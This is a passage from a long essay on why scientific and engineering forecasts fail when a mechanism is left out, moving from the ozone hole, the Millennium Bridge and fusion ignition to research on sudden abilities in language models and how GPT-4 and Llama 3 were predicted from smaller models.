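In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Estimates of the eventual global ozone loss changed as laboratories remeasured the reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the loss at about 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

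In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. Forecasters had expected a small global loss over many decades, and no model had predicted a large loss over Antarctica in spring.

The models included chlorine but treated its chemistry almost entirely as reactions between gases. Most stratospheric chlorine is in two compounds that do little harm to ozone. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for clouds to form, and the two compounds react on the surfaces of cloud particles. This frees chlorine in forms that attack ozone once sunlight returns. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986. Farman's team had correctly blamed chlorine but had attributed the loss to gas reactions in the cold. Other scientists favoured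 changes in air circulation or in the Sun's activity.

Measurements made in 1987 settled most of the argument. Aircraft flying from southern Chile into the ozone hole measured a steep rise in reactive chlorine where ozone fell. Laboratory work identified a reaction cycle fast enough to destroy ozone at roughly the observed rate. This is good evidence that restoring the omitted chemistry closes the gap between the models and the observations, which is the hardest of the four conditions for a neglected mechanism. The case is weaker on the condition that the result fall outside a stated range. The published ranges were for the long-term global average, so the hole discredited the models but did not strictly contradict those ranges.

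### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge across the Thames engineered by the firm Arup, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at a time. When large groups crossed, it swayed sideways so much that people held on to the balustrades. Its owners closed it two days after it opened.

Arup's structural engineer Roger Ridsdill Smith told Building's *Not with a bang but a wobble* that two teams in the firm had checked the design in isolation from each other and reached the same figures. The vertical movement was within the limits they had predicted, and only the sideways movement was not. In ordinary walking, the sideways push of a foot is about a tenth of the downward push. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) explain in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that engineers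 had assumed the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would cancel out. A check by a second team won't catch this error if that team makes the same assumption.

Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge* (2003) notes that there were earlier reports of this kind of sway, though few engineers knew of them. Demonstrators had set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975, and Japanese researchers had described a swaying footbridge in 1993. Ridsdill Smith therefore went too far in saying that nobody could have foreseen the problem, as did Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) in describing the phenomenon as previously unrecognised. However, the designers had no figure for the force to use in their calculations. Arup's Tony Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith write in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that no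 earlier description had measured it.

They explained the sway by synchronised walking. By chance, a few people's steps coincide and the bridge moves slightly. Walkers find it more comfortable to step in time with the movement, so more of their pushes coincide and the movement grows. This became the standard account, and mathematicians adopted the bridge as a textbook case of synchronisation. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) starts from this account. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh wrote in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) that the interaction was still not fully understood.

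The 2021 analysis attributes the sway to people trying to keep their balance, and treats any walking in step as a result of the sway rather than its cause. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing left and the other pushing right with equal force. If the bridge then slides left under their planted feet, one person's leg becomes more slanted and the other's more upright. The more slanted leg pushes sideways harder, so the net push is in the direction the bridge is already moving. Each walker therefore adds a little energy to the sway on average, even if nobody is in step.

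Engineers call this negative damping, because damping is whatever drains energy from a vibration. With N people on the bridge, the total is:

c = c₀ + Nσ

c₀ is the bridge's own damping and σ is the average contribution of each walker, which is usually negative. The bridge becomes unstable when N exceeds −c₀/σ. Below that number little happens, and above it the sway grows rapidly, as it did on opening day.

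Belykh and colleagues support this with simulations and a survey of other bridges. In one simulation, the walkers could not change the timing of their steps, and the bridge still became unstable. In another, they tended strongly to synchronise, but the swaying began before they did. An earlier study with the same model had given some support to synchronisation as the cause, but it kept the crowd size fixed in each run, whereas the new simulations added people one at a time. Among about 30 bridges that have swayed under crowds, the survey found little sign of people walking in step. The best estimate, from a Japanese bridge, was that 20% did. Instruments on Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge recorded two sideways vibrations at once, neither at the average walking frequency.

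The result depends partly on how people place their feet to keep their balance on a moving surface. Few experiments have tested what rule people follow when they do this, and one plausible rule would take energy out of the sway instead of adding it. Synchronisation can also make the swaying worse once the bridge is moving. Still, an explanation that fits the observations from many bridges without requiring synchronisation is more convincing than one that depends on synchronisation nobody has clearly observed.

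Arup already had much of the evidence. In July 2000 it put 100 people on the closed bridge and found that each person's sideways force was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith themselves called walkers "negative dampers" and were surprised to find no lower limit to the frequencies at which a crowd could cause swaying. Synchronised walking doesn't easily explain this, because people can slow their steps only so far. Four days after the bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson had suggested that people's efforts to balance caused the problem.

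Arup could repair the bridge without knowing who was right, because it calculated the damping the bridge needed from the measured force. Its plan included 37 viscous dampers, which work like shock absorbers, and the swaying stopped. Correcting the forecast required only a reliable measurement of the omitted force. The explanation matters for other bridges, because a designer who believed in synchronisation might leave dampers off a bridge that sways too slowly for anyone to walk in time with it. Belykh and colleagues call that potentially dangerous.

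### The National Ignition Facility

Bravo released more energy than its designers expected, but the first campaign at the National Ignition Facility released less. The facility, at the Livermore laboratory in California, uses 192 lasers to compress a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. The campaign, which ended in September 2012, aimed for ignition. In practice, this meant getting more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered. Simulations had indicated that the planned design would achieve this, but the best shots released a few thousand joules, less than 1% of the laser energy.

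Daniel Clark and colleagues at Livermore published a new analysis of one of these shots in 2015. Their best earlier simulations had predicted 15 times the measured fusion output. They then added the uneven heating of the capsule and the way the thin membrane holding it in place disturbed the compression, both of which the earlier work had left out or underestimated. With these included, the simulated output fell to 1.5 times the measured value.

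That closes most of the gap, but the researchers already knew the answer when they did it. They also mixed two kinds of error, since the old simulations left out some of the effects and understated others. Forecasts made before later shots are a stricter test. On 5 December 2022 the facility produced 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from 2.05 million joules of laser light. Brian Spears and colleagues, also at Livermore, reported in 2025 that before that shot they had put the probability of ignition at more than 70%. They had combined simulations with results from earlier experiments, so the forecast could allow for the usual shortfall without fully explaining it. One success at 70% is only weak evidence of how reliable the method is.

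### Omissions that lower a result, and explanations that change

The fusion campaign shows that omitted causes can lower a result as well as raise it. Engineers who use simulations to choose a design even have reason to expect a worse result than the simulation predicts. They pick the design that performs best in the simulation, so whatever the simulation omits is more likely to worsen the result than to improve it.

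The first explanation was also wrong or incomplete in most of these cases. Chemists took about two years to correct the account of the ozone hole. The synchronised-walking account of the bridge lasted two decades, and the radioactivity story about Kelvin is still repeated after more than a century.

The radioactivity story may have taken hold in the same way as the lithium explanation of Bravo. In both cases, a striking discovery about an omitted source of energy came soon after the surprise or controversy, and people naturally connected the two. Scientists later added the missing source to each calculation and reported that it mattered far less than people had thought.

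Writers retell Kelvin's story partly because it has a twist. They are less likely to retell a surprise whose first explanation held up, so stories like Kelvin's are poor evidence that most first explanations are wrong.

### What remembered failures can show

The same difficulty affects the surprises. People remember the Bravo test, but few outside the field remember that the 1952 Mike test came within 5% of its predicted yield. A list of famous failures is therefore evidence that experts can be badly wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often they are.

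This problem is at the centre of a dispute about technology forecasts. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, the first author of the paper on flawed risk estimates, argues that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, people should become more sceptical of it but should not stake their lives on the dismissal. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in an essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. They share three examples:

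- In 1933 Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". By the usual account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.
- In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Within four years he was running the first reactor.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903.

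Yudkowsky adds that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts the general conclusion but questions the examples. Rutherford's remark irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so the forecast helped to cause its own failure. Rutherford may even have been concealing what he saw as a potential weapon. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%, so he may have been unlucky rather than wrong. The evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave in 1908, and the original remark could have been an expression of frustration or exaggerated in the retelling. Hiroshima is a poor guide to technologies that companies develop more openly, because the bomb came from a secret wartime weapons project.

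The reply's more important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky wanted examples of failure, and probably either searched for these or knew them because others had. Anyone who searches the whole history of technology will find four striking failures, whether experts are right 1% or 99% of the time. Even if experts had made only 1,000 forecasts and got 99% of them right, there would be ten failures to choose from. Finding four therefore hardly helps to distinguish the two rates. If four forecasts drawn at random were all wrong, that would be very strong evidence for the lower rate.

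Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a forecast that provokes its own refutation makes the future look less predictable, which supports Ord and Yudkowsky. The reply's writer partly conceded this. Another said that Fermi's 10% did not excuse his forecast, because he still thought a chain reaction unlikely only a few years before he produced one, and evidently lacked the information he needed. Anyone who heard "remote possibility" was misled, whatever number Fermi had in mind. A further objection was that someone determined to excuse a failed forecast can always find something wrong with it. Most twentieth-century predictions would look just as unclear under the same scrutiny, so discarding the unclear ones would leave almost nothing to learn from.

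Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the commenters, argued that selected examples can be informative despite the sampling problem if they come from a small set. If there have been only about 100 really important technologies, and both aircraft and nuclear weapons took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies have done so. He also suggested using a collection of abrupt technological advances compiled by the research group AI Impacts. The group chose cases where progress departed from its earlier trend, which is a more neutral rule than choosing cases where experts looked foolish.

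Kokotajlo's argument supports 2% as a minimum, and the true figure could be far higher. But the argument depends on someone's list of important technologies, and it counts cases where the public was astonished, whether or not anyone had made a forecast. The sample also includes only technologies that arrived sooner than experts or the public expected. It would exclude ignition at Livermore, which came ten years after the end of the campaign that was supposed to achieve it. A fair count would include errors in both directions, as well as forecasts that came true.

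### How often stated error ranges miss

Measurements in physics come closer to a fair count, because scientists publish an error range with each result and then measure the same quantity again. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of several physical constants and found that physicists had repeatedly underestimated their uncertainty.

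The physicist David Bailey made a much larger comparison in 2017, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and tests in which several laboratories measured the same thing. If errors followed the usual bell curve, fewer than one in a million pairs of results would differ by more than five times their combined standard error. In Bailey's data, disagreements of that size were up to 100,000 times more common. The error ranges in medicine were about as realistic as those in physics.

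Both studies avoid the selection problem because they cover whole series of measurements, including the unremarkable ones. But neither gives a failure rate for forecasts. A physicist measuring a constant is studying something that already exists, and can usually compare the result with earlier values. Someone predicting how an untried design will behave has neither advantage, so their ranges are probably no more reliable than the physicist's.

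Ordinary mistakes account for part of the problem. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Scientists can also share a mistake for a long time. Biologists reported for more than 30 years that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem for the two methods of widening error ranges that Hatfield tested. William Press's 1996 method treats each measurement as either sound or worthless and estimates the share that are sound. Press applied it to the expansion rate of the universe when measurements disagreed by about 20%, and his answer has held up well. Bernal and Peacock's 2018 method assumes that every measurement is off by some unknown amount and that its error range is also the wrong size. Both methods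 depend on disagreement between independent results, and Hatfield warns that they will still understate the risk if the hidden errors are related in unknown ways. Kelvin's estimates for the Earth and the Sun agreed with each other, so neither method would have widened their error ranges much.

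## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

The best-known claim of surprise about language models rests on graphs that researchers drew after the results were in, whereas in most of the engineering cases someone had calculated an answer beforehand. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots published task scores from five families of models against the compute used to train each model. On some tasks, models across a wide range of sizes all did about as well as guessing, but models beyond a certain size scored far higher.

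Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10^23. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

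They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, because the smaller models' results form a flat line, and extending it predicts no improvement. The graphs show what that extrapolation would have missed, but they don't include any forecasts people had made, so on their own they can't satisfy the first two conditions for a neglected mechanism.

One case in the paper did involve an explanation that later results could test. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the design, because GPT-3 reads text in one direction and learns only to predict the next token. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design and still beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters,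 so more compute was enough without the change GPT-3's developers had suggested.

Compute alone doesn't determine whether a model has an ability. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data, with more computer code and more languages, or a better architecture. A graph of scores against compute leaves out both factors. But nobody had retrained PaLM, removing these differences one at a time, to see which mattered.

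### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that gets none.

Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting the whole task right is then p^L. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find the length of task the model can complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. The table gives the results for a ten-step task.

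| Success per step | Success on the whole ten-step task | Average number of wrong steps | Task length with 50% success (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 69.0 |

Success per step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, but success on the whole task rises more than eightfold. Earlier progress is hard to see in the whole-task score, which goes only from 0.001 to 0.03 when a model makes the large improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 per step. It is even harder to see on a small test, because a model with a 0.001 chance of success on each question will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

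Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. The improvement was gradual when they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance when the whole answer had to be right.

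"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple choice gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. If that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38 while the leading wrong option falls from 0.40 to 0.35, the score on the question goes from zero to one. The paper also raises the possibility that some jumps are flukes, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which to find one.

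Scoring can even produce a jump where nobody had reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The experiment doesn't prove that scoring created all the jumps in BIG-Bench, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

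In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that partial credit smooths some of the curves but doubts that this makes the jumps unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use to them even if it earns partial credit. In a ten-step program, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 99% raises the success rate of the whole program from about 10% to about 90%. The success rate of the whole program is what matters to a user, or to someone worried about misuse, however smoothly the rate per step improved.

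A forecaster who knew the scoring rule and the gradual trend in success per step could calculate the jump in advance. If they saw only whole-task scores, they would be surprised even after accounting for every cause of the model's improvement, because they would have missed how the test converts that improvement into a score. Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that smoother measures could predict the strict ones in practice, which would require extrapolating from small models.

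The formula p^L is also too simple, as both groups acknowledge. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named a word at each turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At that accuracy they could have continued for a long time, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, kept the total right through 15 turns in fewer than half of its attempts. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and larger models were just as prone to this.

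DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. A forecaster who had measured success per step in models that answer at once, and assumed it would hold for the next generation, would have left out the effect of reasoning before answering, and no scoring rule could have corrected that omission.

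### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some sudden jumps in ability remain when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with smoother ones. Wei's example is a BIG-Bench task in which models convert text from the phonetic alphabet. The loss on the correct answer, which gives credit for near misses, still breaks sharply from its earlier trend.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide more systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They saved copies of the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, throughout training. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a set of mathematics word problems, all three models stayed at chance until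 their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams using the probability the models gave the right option. This measure has no threshold, so if the original scoring had caused the jump, it should have shown gradual progress from the start. The probability stayed flat until the loss reached the same point.

Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. In Du's experiment the score improved before the jump, but no model did better than 0.75, which is the score for guessing 25% on each of four options ((0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75). The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning any right ones. The same could explain some of the smooth improvement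 in LaMDA, although Du and colleagues measured it only in their own models.

These results suggest that the original graphs omitted a variable, pretraining loss, which tracked scores regardless of model size. Forecasters who use it still can't predict where the jump will be, because the models showed no sign of it until one model's loss fell below 2.2. That threshold also applies only to those models' text and tokenizer.

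### Variation between random starts

Before training, developers set a model's parameters to random values and shuffle the training text. A number called the seed determines both the values and the order of the text. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell from their graphs whether a difference in ability comes from size or from the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds. For one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models could add the longer numbers, while others, identical except for the seed, mostly failed.

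As the models grew, the proportion of runs that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the typical run goes from failure to success although the odds have changed only modestly. A researcher with one run per size would probably see a sudden ability, but this depends on the seed. On a counting task, performance jumped abruptly across model sizes with one seed and followed nearly a straight line with another.

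Size still mattered, because models with a single layer never solved the longer sums, even though they were perfect on numbers of the length they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues found a minimum capacity well below the size at which most runs succeed. An estimate of that minimum from a graph with one run per size would be too high.

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, they replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and the clusters remained.

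Retraining a large language model 80 times would be very expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one group still scored near zero and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored that well with only 10%.

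This suggests that MMLU scores may jump simply because a model can't show what it knows until it learns to answer with a letter. One result from Du and colleagues counts against this being the full explanation. Their models improved steadily on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, while their MMLU scores stayed flat. They think MMLU's questions are simply harder. Resetting part of a trained model is also a rather artificial way to imitate a new training run, and it may exaggerate problems with format.

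The most useful finding for forecasters is that pretraining loss varied only a little around a single typical value across the 80 seeds, even where MMLU results split into two groups. A developer could therefore forecast the loss almost perfectly and still not know whether the model would have the ability. The S-shaped curves that convert loss into a score give one score for each loss, and where results split, that score may be an average that few runs come close to. A better forecast would give the probability of each outcome. In these experiments a surprise can be pure chance, and knowing more about the causes would change the odds without showing which outcome a particular run will have.

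### Attention patterns

Chance doesn't explain what differs inside a model that has the ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

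In one task, the model reads the digits from 1 to 9, then the digits from 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded by the end of training. Some smaller models never did. Those that succeeded learned at widely different times, and larger models learned earlier on average. In each case, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Since that probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

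Language models use components called attention heads to control how much each earlier token influences the prediction of the next one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to those tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads weighted the tokens almost equally. Afterwards, one head attended to the token immediately before the current one, and another attended to the token the model needed to copy.

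To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same text to the last copy of the model without the ability and the first copy with it. They then replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time in the earlier copy with the pattern from the later copy. This identified the 16 heads with the largest effect on the right answer. Replacing the patterns of all 16 together, with nothing else changed, recovered most of the missing performance in the earlier copy. The same method worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

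This comes close to meeting the fourth condition, which requires evidence that restoring an omitted cause closes the gap. However, the borrowed pattern came from a model reading the same text, so it gave the earlier copy the location of the answer. The experiment shows that the earlier copy could already use the information once it had the location, but had not learned to find the location itself.

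Baherwani and colleagues studied that kind of learning more directly with artificial tasks whose correct patterns they knew. In one, the model receives 16 random bits and must predict another 16, each of which depends on three of the input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell abruptly each time the model learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. Longer inputs made the search much harder. In a second task, models given rows of 512 cells made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, models started to learn after about 100 steps.

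Forecasts based on compute or average loss leave out this search, so the surprise comes partly from an omitted cause and partly from chance. Including the search wouldn't let a forecaster predict when an ability will appear, because models trained with different random seeds learn the pattern at different times. But it would help explain why some abilities are more likely than others to appear suddenly.

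Baherwani and colleagues defined each ability by a single piece of text, because models learned to handle different examples of the same task at different times. The important heads only partly overlapped between examples. A benchmark with thousands of questions averages over many small jumps, so its overall score can rise smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly.

### Forecasting an ability from an internal precursor

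*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, points out that changes inside a model and changes in its behaviour need not happen at the same time. If the internal change comes first, it could serve as a warning of the change in behaviour.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested forecasting on an ability called induction. A model that has read "A B" earlier in a text uses induction to predict "B" when it reads "A" again. In the simplest version, one attention head records, at each token, which token came before it. A second head can then find the token that followed "A" last time. The first head is a precursor because induction depends on it and it can form before induction appears.

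Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and checked the precursor at regular intervals. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. An alarm went off when the precursor passed a fixed strength, a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run. The models acquired induction in almost the same order as their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977).

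Watching the training loss gave as good a ranking as the precursor did, but the warning came later. The median warning was only 50 steps, and by then the ability was already appearing.

Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and the actual time fell within that range in all 15 of the others. A forecast made without looking inside the models would have needed a range 1,750 steps wide to cover every run. Howe then applied the same rule to new models without adjusting it. It was right for all 10 wider models trained on text with less repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

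To measure how often the warning gave false alarms, Howe built models that could not acquire induction. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the mechanism. None of them triggered the warning.

Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction. The precursor now formed even in models that could not acquire induction, and all 10 of them gave a false alarm. Also requiring some early improvement on repeated text removed every false alarm and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. This combined rule gave no false alarms in any of the study's 33 models that were blocked from acquiring induction.

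The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold when the training method changed. Halving either the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters, or the amount of text per step more than doubled the delay. Howe found that the alarm came after a fairly constant fraction of the steps needed to reach the ability, about 84%. A new rule based on this fraction was right for all five models in a further test, but its range was much wider. After an alarm at step 5,000, it would predict induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

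This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that adding a mechanism can improve a forecast, since Howe fixed the rules before training the models that tested them, but it applies to a narrow kind of forecast. The warning comes during training, when a developer has already committed most of the budget, so it can't replace a forecast made before training. It also requires knowing the precursor. Howe tried a more general warning signal without this requirement on a different kind of training problem, but it gave false alarms on new runs.

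Howe ran the study on a single graphics card and lists its limits. It covers one ability in very small models, and most of the evidence comes from models trained on artificial languages. In public models from three families, the precursor appeared before induction. But induction appeared at the same checkpoint in every Pythia model he checked, so he couldn't use them to test whether the method predicts differences between individual runs.

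### From small models to the largest ones

Pythia's 410-million-parameter model is more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3, released in 2020. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how abilities can appear suddenly than of how often this will happen in a frontier model.

The argument about scoring carries over best to current models, because it is arithmetic and doesn't depend on model size. It matters more now that developers give models long tasks, in which one unnoticed mistake can ruin the result. The specific numbers don't carry over, because a model's success rate per step changes during a task and depends on how much it reasons.

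Variation between random starts is harder to judge. In both the Pythia and Qwen experiments, larger models were more reliable, which suggests that the random start matters less for abilities well within a model's capacity. But a frontier model will presumably be near the limit of its capacity for some harder ability, and the random start could matter there. It is more likely to determine whether the model has a specific ability than to change its average score on a broad benchmark. Governments and safety researchers often ask about such abilities, for example whether a model can find a certain kind of software flaw.

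The evidence on attention patterns and precursors generalizes least. Copying a token is far simpler than finding a software flaw, and Howe notes that researchers don't know the precursors of most abilities that people worry about. The experiments with Pythia and with induction also cover only pretraining, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning produces abilities suddenly, or whether an internal warning would still work when it is used.

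Repeating these experiments at full scale would require training a frontier model from many random seeds, along with versions that are blocked from acquiring the ability. Developers generally train each model once and have no blocked versions to compare it with. Howe suggests that they start with the blocked versions, by removing the training text that an ability depends on.

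## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

Some developers have published the forecasts they made by extending trends from small models to a much larger one. The best known are in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

### Published forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI forecast two quantities for GPT-4. One was its final pretraining loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The actual loss was almost exactly on the curve that OpenAI had fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

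The other was GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The smaller models used for this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

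Leaving out the hardest problems made the forecast possible, because the logarithm of a pass rate is undefined when the rate is zero. But a new ability would have been most surprising on those problems.

OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. A task called Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. The model has to ignore the outcome, since a good bet can lose and a bad one can win. Scores had fallen as earlier models grew, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but it got nearly every question right. OpenAI reported no forecast for this task and proposed no cause for the reversal, so the case can't count as an example of a neglected mechanism, but it shows that a consistent trend in small models may not continue in larger ones.

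In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used smaller models to forecast the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The largest model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations of training compute, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs behind the forecast. Meta first fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions the model got right. The second fit also included Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs. The forecast was slightly below the actual score.

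The Llama 2 models had a different data mix and tokenizer, so Meta was assuming these differences would not change how loss on the answers translates into a score. On ARC Challenge, the assumption caused little error in the forecast.

Another result from the same project shows how testing a small model can lead forecasters to expect too large a gain in a bigger one. Near the end of training, Meta gave an 8-billion-parameter model extra text that included the training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its score on separate GSM8K problems improved by 24%. The same treatment made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, which Meta thinks could already reason well enough without it.

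### Why forecasts for single tasks fail

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, so their published successes don't show how often the method works. The strongest evidence of failure is the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. Its data came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which had reached a much more optimistic conclusion from the same models. The earlier paper predicted an average over 17 of the 46 tasks, chosen because models in its range of compute scored above chance on them, and left individual tasks to future work. Errors on different tasks partly cancel in an average, so predicting it is useful for comparing two training methods but little help in forecasting a particular ability.

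The figure of 18 in 46 is the share of tasks that Lourie and colleagues counted as predictable, not the success rate of forecasts. A task qualified if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose scores stayed flat and then climbed did not qualify, although a forecaster using an S-shaped curve might have predicted it well.

No single property of the tasks separated the failures from the successes. Whether a trend appeared depended on the set of models as well as the text used to measure loss. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in one project because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. A trend appeared in another project with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues concluded that forecasters have to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on one.

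Krajewski and colleagues got much better results by controlling these conditions. They trained 130 models on fixed mixtures of text and fitted scores on 12 benchmarks directly to compute with the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

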